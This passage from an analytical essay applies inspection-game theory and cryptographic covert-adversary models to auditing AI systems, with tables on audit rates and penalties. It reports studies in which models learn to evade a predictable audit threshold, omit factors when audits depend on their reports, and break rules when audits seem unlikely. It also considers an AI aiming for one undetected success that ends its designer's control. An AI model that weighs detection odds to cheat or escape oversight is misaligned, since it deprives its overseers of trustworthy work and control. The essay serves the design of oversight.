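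| Payoffs | Audit rate | Good behaviour | Share of all work that is bad and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Gap doubled to 10 | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch raised to 9 | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Doubling the gap halves the audit rate but leaves good behaviour at 60%, so more bad work goes unnoticed. A harsher penalty would improve the solver's behaviour if the auditor kept auditing 20% of the work. But the auditor would then catch too little for the work to be worth auditing, so it would audit less until misbehaving was worthwhile for the solver again. Theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and Agarwal and colleagues trace it to George Tsebelis's papers from 1989 and 1990. By the same logic, rewarding the auditor more for each catch improves the solver's behaviour without changing the audit rate.

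People only partly follow this logic. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, inspectors did inspect less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. A harsher penalty may therefore deter some offences even when nobody has fixed the audit rate.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches 80% of bad work and wrongly condemns 10% of good work. Good behaviour then lowers the AI's chance of a penalty when audited by only 70 percentage points, so the audit rate needed to offset a gain of 1 rises from 20% to about 29%. If audits condemned good and bad work equally often, no audit rate would deter misbehaviour.

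### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the designer can fix the audit rate in advance. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in *Inspection games* how an inspector becomes the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and committing to it. With a gain of 1 and a gap of 5, a binding audit rate of 21% makes good behaviour the AI's best response every time. With a gap of 10, 11% is enough. The harsher penalty then reduces the audits needed without making behaviour worse.

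It is hard to keep to the rate when every audit finds good work. After a year without a catch, the audits will look like a waste of money, although they may be the reason the work was good. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that would help, in which the auditor flags suspicious answers and a judge reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random draw that decides this happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither AI can see it. The review rate therefore can't fall below that probability, even if the auditor never flags anything.

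The designer also needs enough audits to last the whole period. In a talk about inspections over time, von Stengel said that an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, as long as some inspections remain. If a designer can run only 50 audits a month and the AI can tell when the last one is over, audits no longer deter it for the rest of the month.

If the designer can commit, the formula seems to justify almost no auditing, because with a gap of 500 a rate just above 0.2% is enough. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a customer who pays an AI provider that might secretly use a cheaper model. The customer can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment if an inspection goes well, so there is no best contract. A best contract does exist if the customer can't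 commit to inspection rates, or if an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. A designer's penalties are also limited, since the designer can do little worse to an AI than retrain it or shut it down.

### Frequent and rare audits in training

An experiment also gives evidence against relying on rare, severe penalties. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to maximize their scores from a flawed automatic scorer, and audited a random share of the answers. For each audited answer, they replaced the flawed score with one from a better scorer and subtracted a fine if the flawed score had been too high by more than a set amount. They kept the expected fine constant, so halving the audit rate meant doubling the fine.

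Becker's theory predicts that all combinations of audit rate and fine with the same expected fine deter equally well. But raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the models' win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large fines did barely better than no audits. Part of this advantage may be unrelated to the fines, because frequent audits also replaced more of the flawed scores with accurate ones.

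Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the flawed scorer rated it much higher than a second scorer did. Random audits were just as effective per audit, and the number of audits didn't drift as the models changed. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered a check. Wang and colleagues see this as a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate.

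To test whether an auditor gives up as their theory predicts, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one as a solver and one as an auditor. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. In the main version, a controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked. The table shows how often the solver gave a wrong answer to problems it had not trained on.

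| Version | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

On another set of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it also solved fewer problems, because it declined to answer much more often. It tended to decline the problems it was more likely to get wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer everything, it failed on 99% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85% of all the problems. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

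Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor had almost stopped auditing by halfway through training, when it was declining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that auditing was no longer worth the penalties once correct solutions became common, as in the inspection game. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and gained only 1 for catching a bug, so it may have stopped because bugs were hard to find.

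### Do AI models weigh the risk of getting caught?

In training, a penalty makes a behaviour rarer by changing the model, even if the model never thinks about the penalty. Whether a finished AI would take an announced audit rate into account is a separate question. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. When they could see the expected payoff of every report, they almost always picked the one with the highest payoff, which meant leaving factors out if the chance of an audit depended on what they reported and telling the truth if it didn't. They told the truth much less often when they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the best report themselves.

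The paper also simulated reporters that always gave a best response. With audits that didn't depend on the report, all of them told the truth. With a floor of 10% for such audits, they told the truth in 98.4% of cases.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that announcing a penalty can reduce compliance. They told twelve models to choose a supplier under a regulation that required certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Ten of the models complied every time when no fine was mentioned. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve complied less often, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 100% to 34%. The other five complied as often as before.

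Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a 2000 study of daycare centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they treated it as a price. A designer who announces a weak penalty for something may likewise do worse than one who simply forbids it. But in the AI experiment the company would have paid the fine, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI would respond to a penalty of its own.

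### Agents who settle on the worst equilibrium

Even when agents respond to penalties, there may be more than one equilibrium. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider a principal who commits to audit rates for many agents, such as applicants for a benefit. The agents then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal.

In the simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant entitled to 1 who claims 2 gets 2, but has to pay 4 if an audit exposes the lie. If the principal audits a share p of the claims for 2, lying yields 2 − 4p on average and honesty yields 1, so lying is better only when p is below 25%.

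At an audit rate of exactly 25%, low applicants are indifferent between lying and being honest, and Das and colleagues assume that they all lie. At an audit rate of p, the principal's average payoff after payments, penalties and audit costs is p if all the low applicants lie and (4 − p)/2 if everybody is honest. The principal therefore gets only 0.25 at an audit rate of 25%, but 1.87 at 26%. The payoff approaches 1.875 as the rate falls towards 25%. No rate is exactly optimal, because any rate above 25% is slightly worse than a lower one that is still above 25%. A small safety margin above 25% lowers the payoff only slightly.

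This pessimism is milder than maximin because it assumes the agents follow their incentives. At an audit rate of 26%, lies would still hurt the principal, but Das and colleagues don't plan for them because lying would also leave the liars worse off. A principal who guarded against low applicants lying whether or not it benefited them would audit every high claim. This would yield 1 if they all lied, but only 1.5 if they were honest. The milder criterion suits a designer who knows what several AIs stand to gain but not how they would break ties.

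Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts a principal who commits, because the principal can lower the audit rate in proportion and leave every agent's incentives unchanged. They also show that the principal never needs to audit claims too low to be worth faking, and that the audit rate for other claims depends on how much an agent would gain from a false claim compared with the penalty for it.

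A designer can therefore set the audit rate for each kind of task by how much the AI gains from misbehaving on it. If the gap is 5 and the AI gains 0.5, 1 and 2 from misbehaving on three kinds of task, audit rates just above 10%, 20% and 40% respectively deter it, however much the misbehaviour would harm the designer. A designer who can only intercept sabotage would instead start with the tasks where it does the most damage.

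### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a standard model of an opponent between the honest and the fully malicious. This "covert adversary" is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. The model comes from research on how several parties can compute a result together, such as the outcome of a vote, without revealing their private data. Researchers traditionally assumed either "semi-honest" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can, or "malicious" ones, who may do anything. Security against malicious parties is stronger but takes more computation. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). They were thinking of companies and institutions that couldn't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

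A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This guarantee covers every possible adversary, including one that doesn't mind getting caught and may cheat anyway. In the 2007 conference version, Aumann and Lindell explain that ε has to apply to each attempt because a party that is honest 99% of the time can't be caught more than 1% of the time, however good the protocol is.

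Their strictest definition also requires that a cheat who gets caught gains nothing, since bank robbers are harder to deter if they can keep the money. In the example with a gain of 1 and a gap of 5, the AI kept its gain even when caught, so deterrence required an audit rate above 20%. If the audit also takes away the gain, misbehaving yields 1 × (1 − a) − 5a at audit rate a, and the rate only has to exceed about 17%. Auditing work before anyone uses it can take away the gain, so it can improve deterrence as well as prevent harm.

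Aumann and Lindell's protocol relies on random checks. One party prepares several copies of an encrypted program, and the other opens all but one at random, checks them and uses the last. With ten copies, a single bad one escapes only if it is the one left over, so the chance of detection is about 9/10. The full protocol needs only three copies for a 1/2 chance of detection. In one of the best protocols against malicious parties at the time, the number that had a similar effect on the workload had to be at least 680. In *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009) achieved a detection rate of 1/4 with roughly twice the work of a protocol against semi-honest parties, provided that most of the parties are honest.

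The covert model fits an AI that needs many small successes and would lose its position if caught. At a detection rate of 1/2, its chance of making ten independent attempts undetected is less than one in a thousand. But an AI that needs only one success has an even chance of avoiding detection, and if that success would end the designer's control, the threat of a later penalty would not deter it.

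### Checks under each assumption

The AI shouldn't know which tasks will be audited next, as in the two-task example, but a designer who wants to deter cheating should publish the audit rate. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) recommends this for projects that run calculations on other people's computers. The supervisor advertises the checking scheme so that rational users will see little reason to cheat.

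If the AI does the most harm it can, publishing how often its work is checked makes no difference. But a designer who relies on a model of the AI's behaviour should hide the checking rule in case the AI adapts to it.

| Assumption about the AI | Amount of checking | Placement | Randomness | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the most harm possible | Until another check costs more than the harm it would stop | Where sabotage costs the designer most | Needed unless the designer checks everything | Hide the choice of tasks; hiding the rate doesn't help |
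| Weighs gain against penalty, and the designer can commit | Just above the gain divided by the gap | Where the AI gains most relative to the penalty | Needed | Publish the rate, hide the choice of tasks |
| Weighs gain against penalty, and the designer can't commit | Equal to the gain divided by the gap, with some misbehaviour remaining | Where the AI gains most relative to the penalty | Needed | Hide the choice of tasks; an announced rate isn't credible |
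| Covert | Enough to detect each attempt with a chosen probability | Wherever cheating is possible | Needed | Publish the detection rate, hide the choice of tasks |
| Behaves as a model predicts | Wherever the predicted harm exceeds the cost of a check | Where the model predicts misbehaviour | Not needed if the model is right | Hide the rule |

The assumptions conflict most over where to place checks, as in the two-task example. A designer who is unsure which assumption holds can check irreversible actions before they take effect and audit a random share of everything else, at a rate high enough to deter misbehavior.
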